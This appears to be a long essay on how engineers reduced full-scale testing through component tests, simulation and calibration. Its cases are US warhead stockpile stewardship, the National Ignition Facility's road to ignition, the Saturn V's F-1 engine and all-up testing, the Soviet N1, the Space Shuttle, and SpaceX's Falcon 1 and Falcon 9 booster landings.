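A modern warhead has about 6,000 components, according to the National Academies. Most of them lie outside the part that produces the nuclear explosion, so engineers can still test them freely. For the nuclear part, they set off implosions with substitute metals and photograph them with X-rays. They also experiment underground with amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. When Garwin described the programme in 1997, staff took apart eleven warheads of each type every year to look for signs of ageing.

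Computer models connect these partial results to the performance of the whole weapon. To calibrate a model, physicists simulate an old test, compare the result with the measurements, and adjust the quantities they are unsure of until the two agree. They then use the model to predict how an aged or slightly altered warhead would behave. These predictions are most reliable for conditions similar to those of the calibration tests. They become less reliable as conditions differ more, because an adjustment that made the model agree with an old test may have hidden an error in its physics. Physicists could not detect such an error from the old data.

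The laboratories already relied on models before testing ended. They ran too few tests to cover every condition in which a warhead had to work, so designers filled the gaps by calculation, often with computers that the National Academies committee called primitive by modern standards.

The laboratories now express their confidence as a ratio, which the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) defines as follows:

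confidence ratio = *M* / *U*

*M* is the margin, the difference between the predicted performance and the minimum the weapon needs. *U* is the uncertainty in those two figures. In an invented example, a part must deliver at least 100 units of energy and the model predicts 130, with an uncertainty of 10. *M*/*U* is then a comfortable 3. If engineers change the part in a way that nobody has tested, the model may still predict 130, but the uncertainty might rise to 40, which would reduce *M*/*U* to 0.75.

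The National Academies concluded in 2002 that the United States could maintain its existing warheads without testing if it paid for the necessary work, but that it should not add new, untested designs. Miller and colleagues had earlier told Congress that a third of the designs deployed since 1958 needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems. The National Academies committee replied that nearly all of the problems cited in the debate either could be corrected without a nuclear test or came from inadequate testing during development.

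Ten years later, the National Research Council found that the technical capabilities for maintaining warheads were better than the 2002 committee had anticipated. Its members were now willing to consider some changes to the nuclear parts if they stayed within the range of tested designs, though some proposals would need more scientific understanding than anyone had. They also reported that factories had stopped making Fogbank, a material in the W76 warhead, in the 1990s, and that re-establishing the process took substantial effort. Miller and colleagues had warned in 1987 that written specifications never record everything the workers know.

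Critics say the laboratories now rely too much on simulation. Scheber (2025), in *A Responsive Nuclear Warhead Infrastructure*, quotes an experienced designer's remark that "the codes always lie", and worries that younger designers won't recognise when. The paper also reports a suggestion that the laboratories do about twelve large non-nuclear implosion experiments a year. They did four in 2013 and seven in 2014, and their main X-ray facility did only four in 2023. These numbers can't justify all that Scheber wants, which includes new warhead programmes and faster preparations for a possible test. But the narrower complaint about relying on simulation is reasonable, since designers learn how far to trust a model by comparing it with experiments.

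Neither side can settle the matter conclusively, because nobody has detonated one of these warheads since 1992. Fetter had pointed out that after a test ban, confidence in the weapons might no longer match their reliability. Scientists might lose faith in weapons that work, or become more certain of their own judgement because no experiment could prove them wrong.

The laboratories are moving from repairing warheads towards designing them. The W87-1 is a newly manufactured version of a tested warhead. The W93, for submarine missiles, is a new warhead, but the government plans to base its nuclear parts on designs it has already deployed or tested. Officials expect to certify both without a nuclear test. Neither is the kind of new nuclear design that the 2002 committee warned against, and neither has entered service.

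### The National Ignition Facility

Simulations of laser fusion, unlike those of warheads, can be checked directly by experiment. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in Livermore, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal can a few millimetres across. The can fills with X-rays, which make a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel implode until the hydrogen fuses. The goal was ignition, usually defined as a shot in which the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers to the target. This definition excludes the much larger amount of electricity the laser uses.

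Predictions of the laser energy needed for ignition rose about a thousandfold over the years. Kim Budil, the director of Livermore, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that John Nuckolls had estimated about 1,000 joules some sixty years earlier. Nuckolls had a pencil and a one-dimensional model of the implosion. Before NIF was finished, designers with far better computers expected a target to ignite with about one million joules. The first success took 2.05 million joules, about 2,000 times the early estimate and twice the later one.

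Planners were less successful at predicting the date of ignition and the energy output. *Planning for the National Ignition Campaign on NIF* (Lindl, 2008) set out requirements for a first ignition attempt in 2010 and a formal method for calculating the target's margin. In 2009 officials promised success by 30 September 2012, according to Science News' *Ignition Failed*, and simulations forecast up to 100 times as much energy as the laser supplied. By the end of 2012 the team had imploded 37 capsules with frozen fuel. The best produced less than a fiftieth of the neutrons that would have indicated ignition.

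The laser worked, and a 2012 review for the Department of Energy attributed the problem to targets that did not behave as the models had predicted. Less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than predicted, and the capsule's surface burned off somewhat differently. The physicist Steven Koonin reported in Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* that the best shots gave only 20% of the predicted yield, even after the team had adjusted its simulations for known shortcomings.

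In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, Christopher Deeney, an official of the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, said there was no cause for concern about the warheads. He conceded that accurate fusion models would have led to ignition by then, but said the laboratories could check their weapon models against many past nuclear tests. That distinction is sensible, though it means the warhead predictions owe much of their credibility to the 1,054 tests. The same laboratories had no comparable record of full-scale results for laser fusion, and their simulations of it were inaccurate.

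More detailed simulations later explained much of the failure. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2015) re-examined a shot from March 2012. A one-dimensional simulation predicted 125 times as many neutrons as the shot had produced. The best earlier two-dimensional simulation was too high by a factor of 15, and a new three-dimensional one by a factor of only 1.5. The capsule had imploded unevenly, which a one-dimensional model can't represent. But the physicists did this analysis three years after the shot, when they knew the result and had measurements to guide them. Predicting the next shot was still hard. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* reported that a government review in 2016 concluded that the models were "not capturing the necessary physics".

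The team got closer to ignition by alternating between simulations and shots. The American Institute of Physics' *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) credits the progress to better models and measurements, smoother capsules and a stronger laser. In August 2021 a shot released about 1.3 megajoules, up from the previous record of 0.17, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*. The team achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, ten years after the deadline.

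The number of attempts NIF needed to reach ignition depends on whether one counts every fuelled implosion. Kelli Humbird, a Livermore physicist, says in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success and It's Actually Working* that NIF can do only a couple of dozen ignition shots a year. At that rate, the team could have fired up to about 240 more after the first 37 before it succeeded. Many of those shots tested one change at a time, so the number of successive rounds was probably smaller.

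### Forecasting individual shots

A few days before the successful shot, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's leaders received a forecast that put the chance of ignition at 50.2%. To produce it, according to the laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, a team that included Humbird trained neural networks on hundreds of thousands of simulations and the results of past shots. The team also studied repeat shots of the August 2021 design, whose results varied because no two capsules or laser pulses are exactly alike. From this variation, they estimated how badly small flaws could damage an implosion. They then applied the same range of flaws to the new design, which had a thicker capsule and more laser energy. The same method gave the 2021 design only a 17.3% chance of ignition.

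The shot released 3.15 megajoules. A success after a 50% forecast is weak evidence by itself, and Humbird said at the time that one good prediction doesn't validate a model. The yield forecast was a stricter test. The team had projected two to three times the 2021 record, and the result was 2.3 times. The version of the model that the team later published in *Science* gave the same shot a 74% chance of success, but the leaders saw the 50% forecast beforehand.

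Kustowski, Gaffney and Humbird (2023) went on to predict later shots in the same way, to build up a fairer test of the method. The results since 2021 show what such a model has to cope with:

| Shot | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
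| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| October 2025 | 2.07 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

The record shot of April 2025 used the same improved design that had given 5.0 megajoules in February. The yield rose by more than 70%, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Even a perfect theory of implosions would have needed exact measurements of each capsule and each laser pulse to predict both results.

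Weapons scientists already use ignition shots to test weapon components. The October 2025 shot exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to a burst of fusion neutrons for the first time, according to AFCEA, a military electronics association. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) describes another shot that helped certify that the W87-1 could survive hostile conditions. On a very small scale, such shots give the laboratories data for their models that once came only from nuclear tests.

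Brunton, the facility's director, also reported in February 2026 that damage to the optics had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. An upgrade planned for 2032 would raise its energy to 2.6 megajoules, a quarter more than in the record shot. The designers expect yields above 30 megajoules, more than three times the record, so they are again predicting well beyond the shots they can use for calibration.

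## Apollo and the Saturn V rocket

NASA put a crew on the Saturn V's third flight, in December 1968, and sent them round the Moon. Each launch used up the whole rocket, and the first cost about 180 million dollars, including the spacecraft. The engineers therefore did most of their testing on parts, as at Los Alamos.

The rocket had three stages, which fired one after another. Five F-1 engines, burning kerosene and liquid oxygen, powered the first. The second had five smaller J-2 engines, which burned liquid hydrogen. The third had a single J-2, which had to fire once to reach Earth orbit and again to leave for the Moon. In NASA's *Remembering the Giants* (2023), Robert Biggs, an engineer on the F-1, puts the total running time of all F-1 engines at over 280,000 seconds, or about 78 hours. The 65 engines that flew all worked, and they account for only about three of those hours.

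### Combustion instability in the F-1

An F-1 engine burned about 2.6 tonnes of propellant a second. Its injector, a metal plate about a metre across at the top of the combustion chamber, sprayed in kerosene and oxygen through about 6,300 holes. Burning on this scale is never perfectly even. If the pressure rises a little on one side of the chamber, the droplets there can break up and burn faster, which raises the pressure further. The disturbance then travels round the chamber as a wave, which grows if it gains more energy from the burning fuel on each circuit than it loses. In the F-1, the wave went round about 500 times a second, and with one early injector the pressure swings reached four times the average pressure in the chamber.

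Before the first engine test, engineers suspected that such a large engine would be unstable. They checked with very short firings of a heavy steel chamber nicknamed King Kong, and after some early trouble the demonstration firings were all stable. But instability appeared seven times in the first year of engine tests, in about one test in ten. Biggs admits that the King Kong firings could only have detected an engine that was always unstable. If a fault appears in one firing out of ten, a series of seven firings will miss it nearly half the time.

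At first the instability did little harm, because a sensor shut the engine down. Then, on 28 June 1962, with the engine at full thrust, the shock tore off both fuel lines and the engine burned up. Biggs counts eleven damaging episodes in that period, three of which destroyed an engine.

Rocketdyne, which built the F-1, set up a programme called Project First in October 1962. Rocketdyne's *History* of the programme lists 18 possible causes of instability that its committee considered, from the stiffness of the nozzle to pockets of gas in the pipes. The committee also examined the acoustic theory, which concentrates on the chamber's natural frequencies, and found that it did not explain the F-1 data.

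Wernher von Braun directed NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the Saturn V. That November, he told NASA headquarters that ten years of research had not produced an adequate understanding of combustion instability (Bilstein, 1980, *Stages to Saturn*). Designers therefore had no rules for making a stable injector, and a solution that worked in one engine usually failed in another.

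The physics was difficult because the spray, droplet evaporation, turbulence and chemistry all affected one another, at very different scales of size and time. Computers did not remove this difficulty quickly. Three decades after Project First began, Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, still considered data from full-scale engine tests the largest and most reliable source of information for designers.

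### How many tests and how many designs

Oefelein and Yang report about 3,200 full-scale tests during the whole development of the F-1 engine, about 2,000 of them in Project First. They call the tests full-scale because the injectors and engines were full size, but for the Saturn V as a whole, these were component tests.

The number of designs is less clear. McCutcheon (2021), in *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, reports tests of 210 injector designs. That figure seems to come from multiplying 14 patterns of holes by 15 arrangements of baffles, the partitions that stick out from the injector's face. But the engineers didn't try every combination. The table in the 1993 review, which McCutcheon reproduces, lists only 32, with 1,976 tests between them. One combination accounted for 1,307 of those tests, and eight were tested only once.

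The engineers chose a promising family of designs early and spent most of their tests on its details, rather than searching blindly through 210 possibilities. The figure of 32 undercounts the designs, though, because injectors with the same basic pattern could differ in the size and angle of their holes.

In the final design, the copper baffles were 7.6 centimetres long and divided the injector's face into 13 compartments. They made it harder for a wave to travel round the chamber near that face. No injector without baffles recovered from an instability by itself, whatever its pattern of holes, but baffles alone did not cure the problem.

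Experiments at Princeton University had suggested that fuel burning close to the injector helped to keep the wave going. The engineers therefore widened the fuel holes so that the fuel entered more slowly, formed bigger drops and burned further down the chamber. One injector showed no sign of recovering from a disturbance until they widened its fuel holes from 4.2 to 5.8 millimetres. It then recovered in 183 milliseconds on average, though individual results ranged from 10 to 530 milliseconds.

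They then made the fuel jets meet further downstream than the oxygen jets and slowed the fuel again, and another injector with these changes recovered in 27 milliseconds on average. A later version with different oxygen holes took about 60 milliseconds to recover, until they tilted the oxygen jets beside the baffles and cut the time to less than 13. Oefelein and Yang consider this small change the main reason the injector that Marshall approved for flight in January 1965 was stable.

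Some of the changes introduced new problems. Larger fuel holes caused irregular surges of pressure, which the engineers later reduced by cutting the amount of fuel sprayed along the chamber wall as a coolant. A change to the oxygen jets produced a weak, steady oscillation that they called buzzing. They tried many remedies with only moderate success, but the buzzing seldom did any damage. Because each change could alter the effect of the others, the team could not have tested all its ideas at once. The engineers could use theory to choose which changes to try, but they had to measure how much each one helped.

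### Bombs inside the engine

With a good injector, engineers still had to show that the engine was stable. Suppose they wanted to be 95% sure that it would become unstable in fewer than one firing in a thousand. If they waited for instability to occur on its own, they would need about 3,000 firings without any (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

Rocketdyne instead triggered the instability on purpose. Technicians fixed an explosive charge of just under a gram inside the chamber and set it off within about a second of the engine reaching full power. The explosion produced a pressure disturbance about as large as the normal pressure in the chamber. To pass, the engine had to return to smooth burning within 45 milliseconds. Bilstein reports that instability had lasted more than 1,600 milliseconds in early tests, and that without the charges engineers would have needed hundreds more firings to collect useful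 statistics.

A bomb test shows whether the engine can survive a disturbance, not how often one will arise in normal use. Survival matters more if nobody can predict when a disturbance will come. The method therefore gave the engine a margin against causes that the engineers hadn't identified. In 1967, after NASA had qualified the engine to carry crews, William Brennan, Rocketdyne's head of propulsion engineering, conceded that the causes of the instability were still not completely understood.

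A designer with a complete theory could presumably have skipped many of the 2,000 tests. But that theory would have needed measurements of how sprays burn at the F-1's very high pressure, and Rocketdyne had to build an experimental chamber to get them.

### Other faults on the test stand

The F-1 had a separate problem with the pump that fed it liquid oxygen. Four engines were lost when a vane in the pump broke, each time between 107 and 111 seconds after the start. Investigators looked twice for a reason for this timing and decided it was a coincidence. Fire had destroyed the evidence in earlier failures, but McCutcheon writes that in November 1963 an engine failed without catching fire, and engineers found the broken vane stuck inside the pump. They strengthened the vanes and limited each pump wheel to 3,500 seconds of ground testing. No flight engine ran for more than 800 seconds in total.

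Every engine had to pass two test firings on its own, one as long as a real flight. Workers then installed it in a first stage with four others, and NASA fired the whole stage for 125 seconds. During one of these stage tests, a fuel leak started a fire that led NASA to scrap two engines. The fuel leaked because a mechanic had connected a pipe over a protective cover that someone had left in place. Biggs believes the test probably prevented a disaster in flight. Better theory would not have prevented the leak, since nothing was wrong with the design.

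### The all-up decision

In 1963 NASA planned to flight-test the Saturn V one stage at a time. The first launch would have a working first stage with dummies above it, the second would add a working second stage, and so on. George Mueller, who took charge of NASA's crewed programme that September, thought this would take too long and cost too much to meet President Kennedy's goal of a landing by the end of the decade. He had worked on Air Force missiles, including the Minuteman, whose developers had adopted all-up testing, which means flying every stage live on the first launch. In a memo of 31 October, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963), he asked for the first Saturn V to fly with all its stages live and a complete spacecraft on top.

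Von Braun's staff had learned to build rockets on the V-2, the German wartime missile, and had fired dozens of test rounds before it entered service. One manager remembered their reaction to the memo as "shock and incredulity". Walter Haeussermann, a senior engineer, pointed out that nobody could calculate the chance of success for an all-up launch. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V, showed Mueller models of the Saturn and the much simpler Minuteman and explained the difference. Mueller replied, "So what?" Von Braun also had doubts, but agreed within about a week on condition that NASA kept a fallback plan.

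The arithmetic favoured all-up testing more than they thought. Bilstein describes a step-by-step programme of four flights: one stage, two stages, three stages, and then the rocket with its spacecraft. Suppose each of these four elements has an 80% chance of working whenever it is tried, and always works after its first success. Testing them one at a time takes an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 flights per element, or five flights in total. An all-up programme also loses one flight for every failure, but it needs only one successful flight instead of four. With an average of one failure, it takes two flights.

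All-up testing saves three flights whatever the chance of success, because it merges four rounds into one. It uses up more hardware, since a first-stage failure also destroys the working stages above it. In this example, the first all-up launch would succeed completely only 41% of the time, so the engineers were right to expect trouble, but it is less clear that this was a reason to go one step at a time.

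NASA flew only two Saturn Vs without a crew before it put astronauts on one, and all-up testing doesn't by itself explain why. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* (1975), von Braun recalled that at least ten uncrewed flights had seemed necessary, with the first landing perhaps on flight 17. Bilstein's account of the earlier schedule puts the first crew on the seventh launch. In his memo, Mueller asked planners to assume that two successful flights would be enough, but he kept the seventh as the first crewed flight in the official schedule. NASA therefore cut the number of uncrewed flights to two from the six in Bilstein's account, or from the ten or more in von Braun's.

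### From Apollo 1 to the first landing

The programme's first fatal accident happened on the ground on 27 January 1967, while Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown. They were in the first Apollo spacecraft due to carry a crew, on top of a smaller Saturn rocket. The rocket contained no fuel, so staff had not classed the test as hazardous. But the cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical fault, and killed all three. The hatch opened inwards, and the pressure inside held it shut.

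Crews in NASA's two earlier programmes had sat in pure oxygen on the launch pad without a fire, which made the practice seem safer than it was. Engineers already knew how dangerous oxygen fires were, so better thinking could have prevented the Apollo 1 fire without any new measurements. NASA replaced the hatch and much of the material in the cabin, and set fire to full-size mock-ups to test the changes. Because of these tests, it also decided to mix nitrogen with the oxygen on the launch pad. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968.

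The first Saturn V reached Florida with hundreds of faults, and its countdown rehearsal took three weeks instead of about one. But it flew almost perfectly on the Apollo 4 mission on 9 November 1967. Von Braun told Rudolph afterwards that he had not thought this possible on the first try.

| Mission | Date | Crew | Main purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | No | First Saturn V | Succeeded |
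| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | No | Lunar module in Earth orbit, on a smaller Saturn | Engine stopped early, but main tests completed |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | No | Second Saturn V | Strong vibration, three engine failures |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Yes | Redesigned spacecraft, on a smaller Saturn | Succeeded |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Yes | Orbit round the Moon | Succeeded |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Yes | Lunar module in Earth orbit | Succeeded |
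| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Yes | Lunar module near the Moon | Succeeded |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Yes | Landing | Succeeded |

Apollo 5 was the only uncrewed flight of the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon. The module's computer shut down the descent engine after four seconds because thrust built up more slowly than the program allowed. Ground controllers switched to another plan and fired both of the module's engines. NASA judged the results good enough to cancel a second uncrewed flight.

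Apollo 6 went much worse. About two minutes after launch, the rocket began to shake lengthwise, which engineers call pogo. Two of the second stage's five engines later shut down early, and the third stage's engine would not restart in orbit. Von Braun said, "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon." The foreword to Bilstein's history counts 32 Saturn launches without a failure, but Apollo 6 failed by the standard set before the flight.

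The pogo occurred because the rocket's own frequency came close to the F-1 engines' natural vibration, about 5.5 cycles a second, as its tanks emptied. Apollo 4 had shaken in the same way, but more gently. Engineers put pockets of helium gas in the oxygen lines to act as shock absorbers, which kept the two vibrations from reinforcing each other.

The engine failures were harder to explain. Measurements from the flight pointed to a small pipe that carried liquid hydrogen to the J-2's igniter. The pipe had flexible, accordion-like sections wrapped in metal braid, and it had survived every ground test at pressures, flow rates and vibration levels above those expected in flight. Engineers then tested eight pipes in a vacuum chamber, and all eight broke within 100 seconds. In ordinary air, the hydrogen had been cold enough to liquefy the air around the pipe, which collected under the braid and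 damped the vibration, but in space there was no air to liquefy.

The ground test, like the cyclotron plutonium at Los Alamos, was representative except in one critical respect. The engineers replaced the flexible sections with bends in the pipe. One of the two second-stage engines that shut down had done so only because a wiring error sent it a command meant for the other.

NASA tested the corrected parts on the ground, some only days before the next launch. It did not make another uncrewed flight of the Saturn V before putting astronauts on it. Robert Gilruth, the head of NASA's centre in Houston, had argued for a third uncrewed flight even before Apollo 6. But the lunar module was late, and in August 1968 the spacecraft manager George Low suggested sending a crew round the Moon without one. Dieter Grau, the head of quality at Marshall, won time for one more complete check of the rocket,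 and his staff found many small mistakes. Apollo 8 then flew without a serious fault in the rocket. Seven months later Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, on the sixth Saturn V flight rather than the seventeenth.

### What replaced the missing flights

Mueller cut the number of flights mainly to save time and money. Better design can't have been the main reason, because he made the decision only two months after taking the job, when the F-1 did not yet have an injector fit for flight and nobody had built a complete Saturn V. There was some reason for optimism, since officials had expected half of the ten flights of the smaller Saturn I to fail and the first four had succeeded.

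Compared with von Braun's ten flights, NASA avoided eight. All-up testing accounts for about three of those, by the arithmetic above, and NASA avoided most of the rest by accepting more risk. Mueller's memo had assumed two successful flights before a crew flew, but the crew of Apollo 8 flew after one success and one failure. NASA justified this with ground tests, which had let engineers find and correct many faults that might have destroyed a rocket in flight. Without those tests, Mueller's schedule would probably have added more flights than it saved.

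Apollo 8 succeeded, but flying to the Moon was still dangerous. On 13 April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way there. The tank's heater had safety switches made for 28 volts, but the equipment at the launch site supplied 65. NASA had changed the voltage requirement years earlier, but the supplier never changed the switches. Before the flight, technicians had trouble emptying the tank, so they ran the heater for hours to boil off the oxygen. The switches welded shut, and the heat ruined the insulation on wires inside the tank. In flight, a spark from those wires started a fire.

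The official investigation of the Apollo 13 explosion found that nobody had tested the switches under the load they would have to interrupt. A cheap component test or a careful comparison of two documents would have exposed the fault. More flights might not have exposed it, because earlier missions had flown with the same kind of switch. The crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 carried no lunar module, so the same explosion on that flight would have killed its crew.

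### The Soviet N1

The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, also flew with all its stages live from the first launch, but its first stage never had a complete firing on the ground. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had decided that a test stand for it would take too much time and money. The stage had 30 engines, and each engine had valves that worked only once, so an engine that had been fired could not fly. The engineers fired a sample from each batch and installed the others untested. All four launches failed while the first stage was still supposed to be firing:

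| Launch | What went wrong | Would a ground firing of the whole stage have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| February 1969 | Vibration broke a pipe and started a fire, and the control system shut down every engine | Probably |
| July 1969 | An oxygen pump exploded at lift-off, and the rocket fell back and wrecked the launch pad | Possibly |
| June 1971 | The rocket began to roll, and its controls were too weak to stop it | Probably not, because the roll came from the flow of gases around the base in flight |
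| November 1972 | Six engines shut down as planned, a fire followed and the stage exploded | Probably |

The N1's large number of engines made the task harder. If each engine works 99% of the time, all five on the Saturn V's first stage work 95% of the time, but all 30 on the N1's first stage work only 74% of the time. The designers had allowed for this by letting the rocket fly with a few engines off. This relied on a complicated control system, which also needed testing. It was meant to shut down a faulty engine and the one opposite, to keep the thrust balanced, but on the first launch it shut down a healthy pair at the start and all the other engines about a minute later.

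The comparison with the Saturn V is imperfect because the Soviet programme started later, had much less money, and lost Korolev, who died in 1966. Still, both countries used all-up testing, and NASA had done far more testing on the ground first. At least two of the four N1 failures were of a kind that NASA looked for on test stands, where a failure would destroy an engine or a stage instead of a whole rocket.

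The N1's engineers were learning from their failures. The fourth rocket flew for 107 seconds, almost until its first stage was due to separate, and the fifth had new engines that the engineers could test and then fly. The government stopped the programme in 1974 before the fifth rocket could fly, so the N1 needed more than four attempts, but how many more is unknown.

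## Reusable rockets

A Saturn V could fly only once, so every flight test used up a rocket. Engineers can inspect a reusable rocket after a flight to see what the flight did to it, but first they have to land it intact. NASA and SpaceX, the company Elon Musk founded in 2002, took nearly opposite approaches. NASA spent nine years analysing its Space Shuttle and testing it on the ground and in glide flights, then put a crew on the first flight to orbit. SpaceX launched early, lost many rockets and corrected the design after each loss.

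### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, a disposable fuel tank and a winged orbiter, which carried the crew and glided back to a runway. Before it flew, engineers spent tens of thousands of hours testing models in wind tunnels. They fired the solid booster seven times and ran the main engines for more than 100,000 seconds in total, wrecking several. In 1977 a carrier aircraft released a test orbiter, the Enterprise, five times to glide to the ground. On the fifth landing it bounced and rocked from side to side because a delay in the controls made the pilot overcorrect. Engineers changed the software before anyone flew a Shuttle to orbit.

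The glides covered only the last few minutes of a flight. A return from orbit starts at about 25 times the speed of sound, which no wind tunnel could fully reproduce. NASA did not plan to try such a return without a crew. John Young and Robert Crippen flew the shuttle Columbia into orbit on 12 April 1981 and landed it two days later.

The Space Shuttle's first flight succeeded, but inspectors found 16 heat-shield tiles missing and 148 damaged. When the boosters lit, a pressure wave had bounced off the launch pad, pushed a flap at the tail beyond its limits and bent a support in the nose. Engineers had underestimated the wave because they relied on firings of a small model, whose motors ignited more gently than the real boosters. John Young, the commander, later said he would have ejected if he had known about the flap. On the way down, the nose also tended to rise more than predicted, because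 air behaves differently at such speeds and temperatures than in a wind tunnel. Holding the nose down took about twice the expected flap angle, but the flap could move that far, so this second error did no harm.

NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* later used knowledge from 30 years of flights to estimate how risky the Shuttle had been at earlier dates. It put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on the first flight at 1 in 12, according to Orr (2015). The space history site collectSPACE reports slightly higher figures from a NASA study, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. Managers at the time had believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, and engineers had thought it closer to 1 in 100.

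One safe flight could not have shown who was right, since even a vehicle with a 1 in 12 risk of loss usually survives its first flight. The Challenger accident, which killed seven people in January 1986, came on the 25th flight. On collectSPACE's figures, the chance of completing the first 24 without a loss was about 7%. Either NASA was lucky or the later estimates are somewhat too high, but the managers' figure was far too low in both cases.

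The Soviet Union's shuttle, Buran, made its only orbital flight in November 1988, without a crew, and landed automatically. One flight is too few to show how reliable it was, but NASA could in principle have tested its own orbiter the same way.

### Falcon 1

SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, was small and not very reusable. Musk had budgeted for three launches, and all three failed.

The first launch, in March 2006, caught fire seconds after lift-off because an aluminium nut on a fuel line had corroded in the salt air of the Pacific island where the rocket stood. The second failed a year later when liquid oxygen sloshed in the upper stage until the rocket lost control. The third failed in August 2008 when the first stage bumped into the second just after they separated. The first stage's new engine had kept producing a small thrust after shutdown. Air pressure had hidden this thrust on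 the ground, but in near-vacuum it was enough to close the gap between the stages.

SpaceX could have found all three problems with existing knowledge. Engineers knew that aluminium corrodes near the sea, and the thrust left after shutdown was easy to calculate once someone thought to do it. Musk has said that sloshing was eleventh on the company's list of risks and that the team had concentrated on the top ten. A small team couldn't follow up every risk, but a designer who could think much faster would probably have made some of these attempts unnecessary.

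After the third failure, SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation to correct the problem. It assembled a fourth rocket with limited resources and reached orbit on 28 September 2008, eight weeks after the third launch.

### Landing the Falcon 9

The Falcon 9, which first flew in 2010, is a much larger rocket with nine engines on its first stage, or booster. SpaceX at first hoped to recover the booster by parachute, but on the first two flights it broke up before the parachutes could open. The company then decided to restart some of the engines to land the booster upright.

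SpaceX first tested landing separately, with a vehicle called Grasshopper that made eight short flights in Texas in 2012 and 2013, rising as high as 744 metres and landing each time. But Grasshopper never flew fast, and a returning booster has to fire its engines into air that is rushing towards it faster than sound. Engineers had studied this only with small models in wind tunnels, and nobody had measurements from a real flight. NASA wanted the information for landing on Mars, so in September 2014 it sent aircraft with infrared cameras to film a Falcon 9 booster coming down.

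The company practised over the ocean before it risked a landing platform. These were the main failures:

| Date | What went wrong | Could calculation have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013, ocean | The booster spun, which flung fuel away from the engine's inlet | Possibly, but the forces on a returning booster were poorly known |
| January 2015, ship | The steering fins ran out of hydraulic fluid, and the booster hit the ship | Probably, and a larger tank would have covered the error |
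| April 2015, ship | A throttle valve responded too slowly, and the booster tipped over | Probably not without testing the valve |
| January 2016, ship | One leg did not lock, possibly because of ice, and the booster fell over | Probably not, but a cold, damp ground test might have |

On 21 December 2015 a booster landed on a concrete pad in Florida. BNN Bloomberg's *China's LandSpace gears up to take on Elon Musk and SpaceX* (2025) counts two failed attempts before it, which is right for attempts to land on something solid. It was the eighth attempt to bring a booster down on its engines if ocean descents are included, and the tenth attempt overall if parachute descents are included too. The pad was an easier target than the ship used earlier because it was bigger and didn't move.

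Nearly all these trials were cheap. A customer had already paid for each launch, and the booster would otherwise have been thrown away, so SpaceX risked little more than some fuel, the landing equipment and damage to its ship. It therefore had less reason than NASA to analyse every fault in advance.

Landing took longer to become routine. In 2016 SpaceX landed boosters on five of eight attempts, and in March 2017 it launched a used booster for the first time. By November 2025 it had made 532 booster landings, according to Wicho's *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn* (2025). Scientific American's *China successfully lands its Zhuque-3 rocket, rivaling Blue Origin and SpaceX* (2026) reports that one booster had completed 36 flights by July 2026.

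### The mathematics of landing

A Falcon 9 booster can't hover, because even one engine at its lowest setting produces more thrust than the nearly empty booster weighs. If the booster stopped above the ground, it would start to climb again, so it has to slow to a stop just as it touches down.

Suppose a booster is falling at 200 metres a second and its engine can slow it by 10 metres a second every second. It needs *v*²/2*a*, or 200²/(2 × 10) = 2,000 metres, to stop. If it starts braking at that height but the engine slows it by only 9.5 metres a second every second, 5% less than expected, it will hit the ground at √(200² − 2 × 9.5 × 2,000), or about 45 metres a second. The computer therefore has to keep some thrust in reserve and recalculate the descent as it goes, in three dimensions, allowing for wind and changing mass.

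Engineers can state the task as finding the thrust *T* at every moment that uses the least fuel, under these conditions:

- acceleration = gravity + *T*/*m*, where *m* is the booster's mass, which falls in proportion to the size of the thrust, |*T*|
- *T*min ≤ |*T*| ≤ *T*max, because a running engine has a lowest as well as a highest setting
- height and speed both reach zero at the landing point

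The lower limit on thrust makes this hard. A problem is convex if a blend of any two permitted plans is also permitted and is never worse than the average of the two. A computer can find the best answer to a convex problem by improving a plan step by step. But full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right average out to no thrust, which a running engine can't deliver, so this problem isn't convex, and a computer can get stuck on a poor plan or find none in time.

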